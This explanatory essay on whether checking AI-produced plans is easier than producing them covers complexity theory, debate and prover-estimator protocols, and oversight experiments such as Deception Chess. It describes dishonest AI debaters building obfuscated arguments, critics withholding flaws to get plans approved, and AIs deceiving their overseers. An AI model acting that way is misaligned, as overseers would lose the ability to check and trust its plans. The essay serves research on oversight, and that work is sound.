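If it is 90°F outdoors, 80°F indoors and 120°F in the exhaust, the exhaust air is 40 degrees hotter than the room and the outdoor air that replaces it is 10 degrees hotter, so the machine loses 10/40, or a quarter, of its cooling. Christiano expected a loss of 25–30%, which would mean that a second hose improves cooling by 33–43%. Wentworth's median guess was that a second hose would double the cooling, and he was confident that it would improve cooling by at least 50%.

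Wentworth then made a second hose out of cardboard, hung thermometers around a room and ran the air conditioner with one hose and then with two. He reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that neither of them was right on the measure he had chosen in advance, the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature. The second hose widened the gap by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high.

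But the room was 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, perhaps because neighbouring rooms were cool. Wentworth therefore compared the room's temperature in each test with that in the control test, and found that two hoses cooled it about twice as much as one. Subtracting 13.1°F from the indoor-outdoor gap in each of the other tests instead gives results in between.

| Measure of cooling | One hose | Two hoses | Advantage of two |
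|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between outdoors and indoors, low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Gap between outdoors and indoors, high fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Gap minus 13.1°F, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| Gap minus 13.1°F, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |
| Drop from the room's temperature with the machine off, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |

Wentworth warned readers to be suspicious of an analysis he had chosen after seeing the data, but he believed it. The exhaust was also much cooler than Christiano had assumed, and Christiano's formula predicts a 75–180% advantage for two hoses when given the measured temperatures. Since a hose costs about $20 and the machine $300–500, Wentworth still thought informed buyers would want the second hose.

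An engineer who had designed other consumer products disagreed, arguing that small additions can push a product into a bigger box or a higher price bracket, that shops already sell two-hose machines to people who want them, and that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F, colder than many people like. Christiano had pointed out before the test that the official rating already reduces the stated capacity of one-hose machines by about 15%, so he thought buyers who read the label would be misled by perhaps 10%.

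Two clever people who had read up on the subject, and had a machine and thermometers to test it with, couldn't settle how much a second hose helps an air conditioner. That supports Wentworth's view that ordinary buyers have little chance of noticing the difference. It doesn't show that checking is harder than making, because building an air conditioner would have taken either of them far longer. One reader made this point about Wentworth's whole household list, saying he didn't much care whether he had missed flaws in his refrigerator unless designing a better one would be easier than noticing them.

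### The king and the dairy farmer

Wentworth also argues that it takes expertise to recognise expertise. In *What Money Cannot Buy*, he says that people who know little about computer security can't distinguish real experts from the many confident people who produce insecure systems. Learning the subject first may not help, because a person who can't recognise a good expert may not recognise a good teacher either.

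His main example is from 1774, when smallpox was spreading across Europe. The English farmer Benjamin Jesty had heard that people who caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, didn't get smallpox. He scratched the arms of his wife and two children and infected them with cowpox, and they stayed healthy through this epidemic and later ones. Louis XV of France, who had the best doctors in Europe, died of smallpox that May. Wentworth argues that offering a large reward wouldn't have saved the king, because he couldn't have told Jesty from the many quacks who would also have claimed it.

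However, the king could have tested cowpox without understanding immunity. Giving it to a group of volunteers and counting how many later caught smallpox would have been enough, just as counting seizures was enough for levetiracetam. Doctors had already tested a cruder protection, deliberate infection with a small dose of smallpox, on English prisoners in 1721, and Louis XVI underwent it within weeks of his grandfather's death. But the king had no way to know which of several hundred supposed cures deserved a trial, and if each trial took a year, he would have died long before he got to Jesty's cowpox.

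Wentworth concedes that it is often easier to tell which of several supposed experts is right than to work everything out yourself. He suggests looking for people with something to lose, as Jesty had, and for hobbyists who aren't selling anything. Neither test works well on an AI. However, people can ask several AIs to criticise one another's proposals, and he and Christiano argued about this next.

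### Reviewers who are allowed to miss things

Christiano gave two everyday examples of checking being easier: reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. Wentworth replied that this works only because nobody expects reviewers and investigators to catch everything. If reviewers faced execution for missing a mistake, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that if authors faced execution for making a mistake, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

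This is a fair reply to the claim that reviewing is harder than writing. It doesn't help someone deciding whether to carry out a plan that could kill people, because neither the author nor the reviewer is reliable enough.

Christiano argued that delegation to AI requires only that fraud have a "meaningful probability of being caught." Whether he is right depends on how much damage one successful fraud does. Suppose auditors catch 30% of frauds. An employee who steals a little every month, which is the kind of case Christiano has in mind, has a 97% chance of being caught within ten months (1 − 0.7^10), so a company can survive with auditors this mediocre. But a thief who needs to succeed only once and can then leave with everything, which is the case Yudkowsky has in mind, gets away with it 70% of the time.

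### Flaws that someone has pointed out

Wentworth's strongest case was software security. He argued that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure.

Christiano largely agreed. He attributed the difficulty to the attacker's advantage, since an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one weakness while the defender has to search everywhere. But he made the narrower claim that although it may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, confirming a flaw is usually quite easy once someone points it out. People could therefore have AI systems search for flaws in other AI systems' work and judge only the reported flaws. He challenged Wentworth to produce a program with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone points it out.

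In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that secretly does something bad. The 2008 task was to write a program that blacks out part of an image but leaves the hidden part recoverable. John Meacham won with a short program that replaces every digit of a pixel's brightness with a zero. A bright pixel with the value 255 becomes 000, while a dark one with the value 7 becomes 0. Both appear black on the screen, but anyone who opens the file can count the zeros and read black text on a white page. Few people would notice this when reading the code, but almost anyone can follow it once told. Christiano looked at some of the contest's results and also found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly after someone pointed them out.

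Wentworth answered that the absence of counterexamples proves little. If there were flaws that people couldn't see even when shown them, people would mostly fail to recognise them as counterexamples. He mentioned jury trials, where jurors may not see a flaw in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer points it out. Another reader objected that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions or jurors who ignore them.

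Christiano didn't think the question was so hard to test. Difficulty comes in degrees, so researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm after someone has pointed them out, then for flaws that take ten hours or a hundred. If flaws that nobody can confirm are common, flaws that take a hundred hours should be easy to find. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. The exchange ended without an example from Wentworth. It did not refute Christiano's claim, at least for programs that people can run, but nobody can prove a weakness in a plan to reorganise an economy by breaking in.

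Another reader objected that people could fix each flaw an AI reports until it reports no more, and still not know whether any are left. They would have to trust the AI when it says that everything is fine, which is the kind of claim they can't easily confirm. Two flaws may also be easy to fix separately but very hard to fix together. For example, it is easy to design a medical test that avoids false alarms or one that avoids missed cases, but hard to design one that avoids both.

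An AI critic's failure to find flaws in a plan is still evidence that the plan has none, and the evidence is stronger if the critic rarely misses flaws. Suppose people give a plan a 50% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If the critic finds 90% of such flaws and reports none, the chance falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. If it finds 99%, the chance falls to about 1%. Developers could estimate this rate by planting flaws and counting how many the critic reports. But they can plant only flaws that they, or AIs they trust, can think of, and the critic may miss more of the others. The calculation also assumes that the critic reports every flaw it finds, which an AI trying to get the plan approved would not do.

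### Kempe's proof

In a famous case from mathematics, nobody pointed out a flaw in a proof for eleven years, though the flaw was easy to confirm. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed, while colouring a map of England's counties, that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours. He wondered whether this was true of all maps. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published the flawed proof, which was meant to show that it is.

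Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and considered the smallest of them. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country, the map is smaller than the smallest one that needs five colours, so it can be coloured with four. Kempe then had to put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can have the fourth. If they use all four, he could try to free one by choosing a connected patch of, for example, red and green countries, bordered only by blue and yellow ones, and swapping red and green throughout it. The swap never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

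One swap is enough for a country with four neighbours. For a country with five, Kempe sometimes made two, which the historian of mathematics Robin Wilson identifies as his mistake in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*. Each swap relies on a chain of countries that isolates the patch he is recolouring. The university notes *The Four-Colour Theorem* show that when two of these chains cross, making both swaps can leave two neighbouring countries the same colour, even though either swap alone would have been fine.

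Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 with a map on which Kempe's method fails. Anyone with coloured pencils could confirm the failure in a few minutes by making both swaps. That fits Christiano's narrower claim. But mathematicians had accepted Kempe's short proof for eleven years, and any of them could have checked it. Even in 2012, a lecturer preparing to teach the proof as an example of a false one reported in *Why a flawed proof is worrying* that he found it very convincing, although he already knew it was wrong.

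Trying out examples might not have exposed the mistake either. The theorem is true, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer, so no map needs five colours. Gethner (2009) studied Kempe's method as a computer program and found that it sometimes produces a correct colouring. To catch the error by testing, a sceptic would have needed to try a map on which the two chains cross in the wrong way.

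Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof of the theorem in 1880, which also stood for eleven years before Julius Petersen found a gap in it. Neither Kempe nor Tait was trying to fool anyone. A modern proof checker would have rejected Kempe's argument at the double swap, but few plans are written in a form that a proof checker can read.

### Easier and easy enough

Wentworth suspected that Christiano believed checking is *easy*, not just easier than inventing. Readers on Christiano's side denied this. One of them pointed out that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether someone is good at their job.

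Whether checking is easier than inventing is a separate question from whether checking is easy enough for people to do. Confirming by trial division that 8,053 is prime is no easier than discovering it, but it is easy enough. Checking can also be much easier than inventing and still be too much work. Suppose it always takes 1.2% as much work, the ratio in Leike's example of conference papers, which makes it more than 80 times easier. A plan that would have taken people 10,000 years of combined work to devise would then take 120 years to check, which 120 people could do in one year. If an AI produced a plan like that every week, keeping up would take more than 6,000 full-time checkers. Checking a plan a hundred times larger would take 12,000 years of work.

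Extra time also doesn't help a checker who lacks the necessary concepts or can't work out which questions to ask. Wentworth thinks this is the usual difficulty, and that people overlook it because cases of it are hard to describe. He also argues that if people's survival depends on an AI having some property they can't verify, it doesn't matter how many other properties they can check. He suggests that such properties might include whether the AI is strategically deceiving them and whether it is building another AI. Christiano's side replied that strategic deception covers many different behaviours, and that people can learn from the ones they detect.

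To get around this problem, Leike proposed in 2022 to use an AI only good enough to help with safety research, and to throw away any of its work that people couldn't rigorously evaluate. Under this proposal, it's fine if people can't check some plans, but the plans that pass must be useful enough to make AI safe in time. Yudkowsky thinks they won't be.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic than ever, but he wrote that current methods rely on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. His team had spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard tasks without clear right answers, and hadn't made much progress. Once people no longer understand what AI models are doing on many tasks, he expects alignment work to feel like trying to improve a score on a test nobody can see or fully trust.

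## What complexity theory proves about finding and checking

Wentworth traces computer scientists' belief that checking is easy to complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much work problems take. Its most famous open question, P versus NP, is whether finding an answer can be much harder than checking one.

### Guest lists and 3-SAT

Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and 400 demands to meet, each with up to three parts, such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". The host wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, where each guest is a variable that can be true or false and each demand is a clause. There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. To check one list, the host only has to read each of the 400 demands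 once.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is the guest list. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly translate any NP problem into it. One such problem is whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines, so a fast method for finding guest lists would also find such proofs.

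Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve a problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. One of Wentworth's readers concluded from this that checking never has to be harder than finding, since the checker can run the finder's method and see whether it answers "yes". But this helps only if the checker has the method and knows that it is reliable.

A checker who can judge unfinished answers is much more powerful than one who can judge only finished ones. Suppose the host has a friend who can always tell whether a half-written guest list can still be completed. The host asks about the first guest, writes down a choice that works, moves on to the next, and has a full list after 100 questions. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves a similar result for language models, where a checker that can tell whether the beginning of a text can still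 lead to a valid whole can make an impossible writing task manageable. So if people could tell at every step whether a plan could still succeed, and each step offered only a few options, they could have written the plan themselves. A plan that people couldn't have invented must therefore contain steps whose value they can't see when the AI takes them.

### What the 2026 refutation changed

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most complexity theorists believe it. Many of them also used to assume the stronger exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Until recently, the best method with a proven guarantee took about 1.3^n steps. That is a few hundred billion steps for 100 variables, which a computer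 can manage, but more than 10^110 for 1,000 variables.

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with computer-checked proofs. Other researchers soon found simpler ones, including an 18-page version that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. OpenAI's algorithm takes at most this many steps, where m is the number of clauses and each O hides a constant:

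(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n · log log n ÷ √(log n))

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also gives an algorithm that, for every constant c > 0, runs in less than 2^(cn) time for large enough n. Like OpenAI's algorithm, it counts the solutions as well as deciding whether any exist.

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. If you ignore the hidden constant and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent equals n when there are 2^16 (65,536) variables, three quarters of n when there are 2^64, and half of n when there are 2^256, which is about 10^77 and not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

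The algorithm's real constants make it useless on any computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. Later work improved on this, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid would gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

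3-SAT may also still be almost as hard as people thought. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 conjecture equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this conjecture, and many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still follow from it, with slightly smaller exponents. Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for many other NP problems. The best method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still takes roughly 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the algorithm to help.

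So finding is faster than researchers believed, but nobody knows a fast way to do it. Researchers had always assumed, not proved, that finding is hard, and AI has overturned part of that assumption. Checking a guest list still takes 400 short steps, whatever anyone discovers about finding one. If somebody invented a practical, fast algorithm for 3-SAT, people could use ordinary computers to find any answer they could quickly check, and would need a superhuman AI less. Christiano's case therefore depends on whether the plans people need come with certificates, not on P and NP being different.

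### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives an example in which nobody supplies a certificate. It is easy to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that just prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose a program H could always predict correctly whether a given program would halt on a given input. You could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H predicts that the program would halt, D runs forever. Otherwise, D halts. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts it will do, so H is wrong about D. Therefore H can't exist.

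It can be hard to determine whether even a very short program will halt. A few lines of code can search through whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halt if they find one. That program never halts, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

Several readers thought Wentworth had made the checker's job unfairly hard, because the proposer didn't have to support the claim that the program halts. If the proposer must supply a certificate, such as "it stops within 5,000 steps", the checker can run the program for 5,000 steps to confirm it. A program that counts to 10^100 would take too long to run, but the proposer could instead supply a short proof that it halts. If the checker can't follow the proof, she rejects the program. Another reader noted that the simplest halting programs are also easy to recognise, because a program with no loops and no calls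 to itself has to stop. Turing's theorem, like Rice's, doesn't rule out judging a single program.

A reader on Christiano's side suggested numbers with exactly two prime factors as a better example of something easy to make but hard to recognise. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes. Someone who sees only the product has no known quick way to tell whether it has two prime factors or three, short of factoring it. Given the factors, they can check quickly by multiplying them and running a fast primality test on each.

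The maker of such a number has the certificate only because of how she made it. An AI that recommends a plan because of patterns it has absorbed from huge amounts of data may be more like someone who has lost the factors. It may be right and still have no argument to give.

Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved a version of Christiano's claim for computer programs in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. An analyser takes a program and finds a true statement about it, such as "x always ends up between 1 and 5". A verifier takes a program and a statement, and answers "true" or "don't know". Any analyser can do a verifier's job, because you can run it and see whether the statement follows from what it found. If there are only finitely many possible statements, a reasonable verifier can do an analyser's job by trying each one. If there are infinitely many, no general method turns verifiers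 into equally good analysers, so finding is strictly harder than checking.

Their paper also proves a version of Rice's theorem for verifiers. Except in trivial cases, a verifier that checks statements about what programs compute and never accepts a false one will sometimes fail to confirm a true one.

### Claims that no flaw exists

Whether a claim has a short certificate depends heavily on its form. The table compares three claims about plans with the equivalent claims about guest lists.

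| Claim about a plan | Equivalent for guest lists | Short evidence that always exists |
|---|---|---|
| A good plan exists | Some list meets every demand | If true, the list itself |
| This plan hides no flaw | No list meets every demand | If false, one list that does |
| This move wins against every reply | The host can meet every demand even if a rival decides on every other guest | None known either way |

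If people can recognise a good plan, the plan itself proves that a good one exists. But the claim that a plan hides no flaw is about every possible flaw, just as the claim that no guest list meets every demand is about all 2^100 lists. Some claims like this have short certificates. If one demand is "invite Ann" and another is "leave out Ann", those two demands prove that the host's task is impossible. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every impossible set of demands. If there were one, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, and most complexity theorists doubt that.

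Some true claims of this kind about programs have no certificate of any length. If every program that runs forever had a certificate proving it, and a computer could check these certificates, you could find out whether any program halts. You would run the program while going through all possible certificates, starting with the shortest, until the program stopped or a valid certificate turned up. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so some programs that run forever have no such certificate. The same goes for the claim "this program will never erase my files", because some programs erase files only just before stopping.

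The claim "this move wins against every reply" is harder still to check. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. If a player claims to have a forced checkmate in ten moves, the opponent replies nine times along the way, so a checker may have to consider 30^9, or about 20 trillion, lines of play. The certificate would have to include an answer to each. Games like this, on boards of any size but with a reasonable limit on the number of moves, belong to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

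A reader of Wentworth's post applied this to AI plans. Checking that a plan contains no hidden message that would end the world is more like a coNP problem. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be more like a PSPACE problem, because the answer depends on how people would respond and what the AI would do next.

Christiano's proposal to have one AI look for flaws in another's work relies on the table's second row, since a flaw in a plan is short evidence against it. If the first AI can answer an objection and the second can object to that answer, the exchange starts to resemble a game.

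### How a weak checker can question a strong prover

A checker who can ask questions can learn things that no short certificate would show her. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out and asks him whether she did. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, because he can't predict her coin, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. So if he answers correctly 20 times in a row, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

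Complexity theorists call this an interactive proof. The party that makes the claim is the prover, and it may be far more powerful than the checker. An early interactive proof, called sum-check, deals with claims such as "exactly K guest lists meet every demand". Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) note in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that no short certificate is known for these claims.

Sum-check works even for a single demand, "invite Ann or invite Bob". Let x be 1 if the host invites Ann and 0 if not, and let y be the same for Bob. The expression x + y − xy is 1 when the guest list meets the demand and 0 when it doesn't. The prover correctly claims that three of the four possible lists meet the demand, so the expression should add up to 3 across all four lists.

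1. The prover adds up the expression over Bob's two options and sends the result, x + 1. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number from a huge range, say 5, and puts it in place of x. This gives 5 + 1 = 6, which the prover now has to justify.
3. The prover sends the original expression with x = 5, which simplifies to 5 − 4y. The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1, and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
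4. The checker picks another random number for y, say 7, and gets 5 − 28 = −23. She then works out the original expression herself, and 5 + 7 − 35 is also −23, so she accepts.

A prover who falsely claims that all four lists work has to start by sending a false expression, such as 2x + 1, which does add up to 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false one almost certainly has the wrong value. At x = 5 it gives 11 instead of 6, and the prover has to lie again to justify the 11. The prover has to keep lying until the last step, where the checker does the arithmetic herself and catches the lie.

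The full method does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, which keeps the numbers small enough to handle. With 100 guests and 400 demands, a false claim has less than one chance in 10^27 of being accepted. The checker's work grows only in proportion to the number of guests and demands, while the standard prover has to go through all the lists. Goenka and Jhanwar show that the algorithms behind the 2026 refutation speed up the prover when there are few demands per guest, without changing anything the checker does.

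Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. A checker with limited time can therefore question a prover she has no reason to trust and confirm that a move wins against every reply.

This doesn't carry over to plans that people judge by reading them. In step 4 the checker could work out the value at x = 5, where the host has neither invited Ann nor left her out, because she had the expression. A host who can tell only by intuition whether a party would go well can judge any real guest list, but has no way to judge x = 5. Theorists model such a judge as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box.

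### Debate

A second prover solves this problem. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AIs take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. According to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), two debaters can convince a weak judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even when the computation includes a black box.

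For example, a judge can test a claim that a chess move wins by having one AI play the move and another play against it, instead of examining 20 trillion lines of play. She watches one game and only needs to recognise checkmate. If both AIs play perfectly, the result shows whether the move wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that the number of rounds determines which problems debate can handle, and that to cover all of PSPACE, debates must get longer as questions get larger.

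Perfect play is a demanding assumption. If the AIs make mistakes, the game may show only which of them plays better. When the researchers Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people, they found a worse problem, which *Debate update* calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater can find.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its publishers made by multiplying two primes. The honest debater says it isn't prime and supports this with a standard test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues, in effect, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and its square root, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but not which. If she could always tell, she could find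 the smaller factor by halving the range about a thousand times.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the dishonest argument looks too different from the honest one. But in their physics debates the two were much harder to distinguish. A long honest argument may also fail if any of its steps is wrong, so a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake without saying where. A judge who checks a few steps will find no mistakes in the honest argument, and almost certainly none in the dishonest one.

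This greatly reduces what debate can be expected to do. Barnes and Christiano had previously extended the theory beyond PSPACE, to problems whose certificates may be exponentially long, by letting debaters cross-examine each other. But this result, like the original one, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments small enough for the debaters themselves to check, which takes the theory most of the way back to NP. They also thought that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

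### What the newer debate theorems prove

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by making the first AI write everything out. Their basic method has three steps:

1. One AI writes out all of its reasoning.
2. The other AI points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. A person judges only that step, and the first AI wins if the step is right.

This is called doubly-efficient debate because it saves work for both the honest AI and the judge. The honest AI needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

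*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the idea with Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted laws that gave him far more power than the legislators who voted for them realised. Expert lawyers would need a long time to read a whole bill closely enough to catch this. An AI as good at drafting as Moses could face an equally skilled opponent, which would only have to point to the phrase that granted the extra power.

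The theorem assumes that the AI can put all its reasoning into steps that people could judge. This may take far more steps than the AI needed. Suppose that it solved a problem in a million steps by using shortcuts it had learned, and that justifying each step to a person would take another million. The full version would have a trillion steps. Writing out only the AI's own million steps and expanding just the one that its opponent disputes would reduce the total to about two million. But this would bring back the obfuscated arguments problem, because one of the AI's million steps may be false without either AI knowing which.

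The opponent also has to notice the bad step, and mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Nobody found the error in Kempe's proof about map colouring for eleven years. The theory deals with this difficulty only by assuming that the AIs can predict what a careful human judge would say about each step.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to make the shorter version safe. One AI, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each one is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses an estimate she says is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. In the RSA-2048 example, with Alice as the dishonest debater, Bob could give each of her two statements a 50% chance of being true. Alice couldn't show that either estimate was wrong without knowing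 where the factor was, so she would lose.

They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, with computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of her smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of her conclusion. Suppose she has a correct argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be right, and Bob gives each step a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, his estimates give her conclusion only a 37% chance (0.99^100), and she may be unable to show that each 99% should have been 100%. The same doubts would barely lower the probability of a conclusion based on 100 tests, any 60 of which would be enough.

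The method therefore rejects correct arguments that are too delicate. This caution protects people from bad plans, but it could also lead them to reject good plans that can be justified only by a long chain of reasoning. A July 2026 revision discloses that an earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since given a simpler method for the same class of stable problems, with a stronger guarantee about what happens when one side plays honestly.

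These theorems apply to AIs that have already learned to play the game well. They don't show that training will produce such AIs, so *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that theories of oversight should put learning at the centre.

### The best refrigerator

All these theorems assume a specification, or someone whose judgement can replace it. A 3-SAT problem includes a list of constraints, and the halting problem includes a program, but the refrigerator on Wentworth's list of household items has no comparable specification.

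Suppose a buyer wants the best refrigerator for her, judged by what she will care about over all the years she owns it. If she could write down a rule that gave every model a score, a computer could score the 200 models a shop might sell in less than a second. Finding the best one would then be about as easy as checking that it was the best.

She can't write down that rule, and until somebody says exactly what "best for me" means, complexity theory has no problem to classify. Counting the guest lists that meet 400 demands is extremely hard, but it could be done slowly by trying every list. Nobody can describe even a slow way to calculate which refrigerator is best for her. Calling her problem too hard for NP would be misleading, because that suggests a faster computer would help.

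She could settle for a partial rule that scores each model on price, capacity and noise. An AI could find the model with the highest score, and she could confirm that the score was correct. But the rule leaves out how the door opens, so she might still discover on delivery that it opens against the kitchen wall.

In a debate, the buyer doesn't have to write down a complete rule, as long as she can answer narrow questions, such as whether this door would hit that wall. But in the theory, her answers are correct by definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that a few human judgements can lead to the verdict people would have reached by checking all the reasoning at great length. If the buyer would check all of it and still underestimate how much a faint hum would bother her at night, a perfect debate would lead her to buy the same noisy refrigerator.

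## Experiments in which weaker judges assess stronger advisers

The debate theorems assume AIs that play well and a judge whose answers are correct. Experimenters can test ordinary judges and existing AIs. In most of these studies, a judge who can't reliably do a task gets help from an adviser who does it better. The experimenters know the right answer, count how often the judge reaches it, and compare that with how she does alone or with other advice.

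*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) bases its experiments on sandwiching, an approach the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model knows more about the task than the people it helps, but less than the experts who mark the results. In the paper's first, simple experiment, people answered difficult questions better with a language model's help than without it.

Experimenters need known answers to score the judges, so they use questions that people already understand. This makes the experiments too easy as a test of Yudkowsky's argument, which is about plans that nobody understands. They are also too hard in one respect, because the judges are mostly students or paid volunteers with a few minutes each, while a government deciding whether to carry out a dangerous plan could give experts months.

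### Two games of Deception Chess

Yudkowsky suggested studying the problem with chess players, and a user called Zane worked out the rules on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. A weak player faces a stronger opponent, and three advisers who are stronger than both suggest moves and explain them. One adviser wants him to win and the other two want him to lose, but he doesn't know which is which.

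In *Deception Chess*, Zane (2023) reported that Alex, the weak player in the first game, beat a chess program without working out which of his three advisers was honest. At the end he thought it was 70% likely to be Aphyer, who was one of the two liars. But both liars had mostly suggested good moves in the first half of the game to gain his confidence, and the program then made several simple mistakes. Aphyer even talked Alex out of a bad move that Zane, the honest adviser, had recommended by mistake. Later Zane found a sacrifice that led to a simple win, but Alex rejected it because it looked like a trap.

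Max, the weak player in the second game, was new to chess and had stronger advisers. He was short of time and took a rook with his knight, as one of the lying advisers suggested, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. His opponent took his queen on the next move and soon checkmated him. Max said afterwards that he was sure the honest adviser was lying.

The advisers couldn't discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles. A dishonest adviser can find a general principle to support almost any move. This fits the worry that judges do worse as the gap in skill widens. But the evidence is very weak, because Max also struggled with chess notation and the clock, and Zane never organised a third game.

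One reader thought that, with enough time, Alex or Max could have settled disputes between two advisers by making them play out the position against each other. People would need a simulation they had reason to trust to test a plan this way if they could carry it out only once.

### Critics and debaters before 2025

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well the same language models could produce an answer, judge whether an answer was good, and criticise it in words. A human checker needs the criticism, because with only a verdict she has to trust the AI. People who read the models' criticisms of summaries found flaws they would otherwise have missed. But the measurements suggested that a model could sometimes detect a bad answer without producing a criticism that explained the flaw.

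*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Whether models become easier or harder to oversee as they grow depends partly on which ability improves faster.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For AI judges the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote the story, though, so they were partly supplying the judge with evidence.

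Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where there was often no text hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting a weaker AI judge answer alone. These tasks are closer to Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, in which the blueprint isn't hidden either.

### How easily a wrong adviser persuades people

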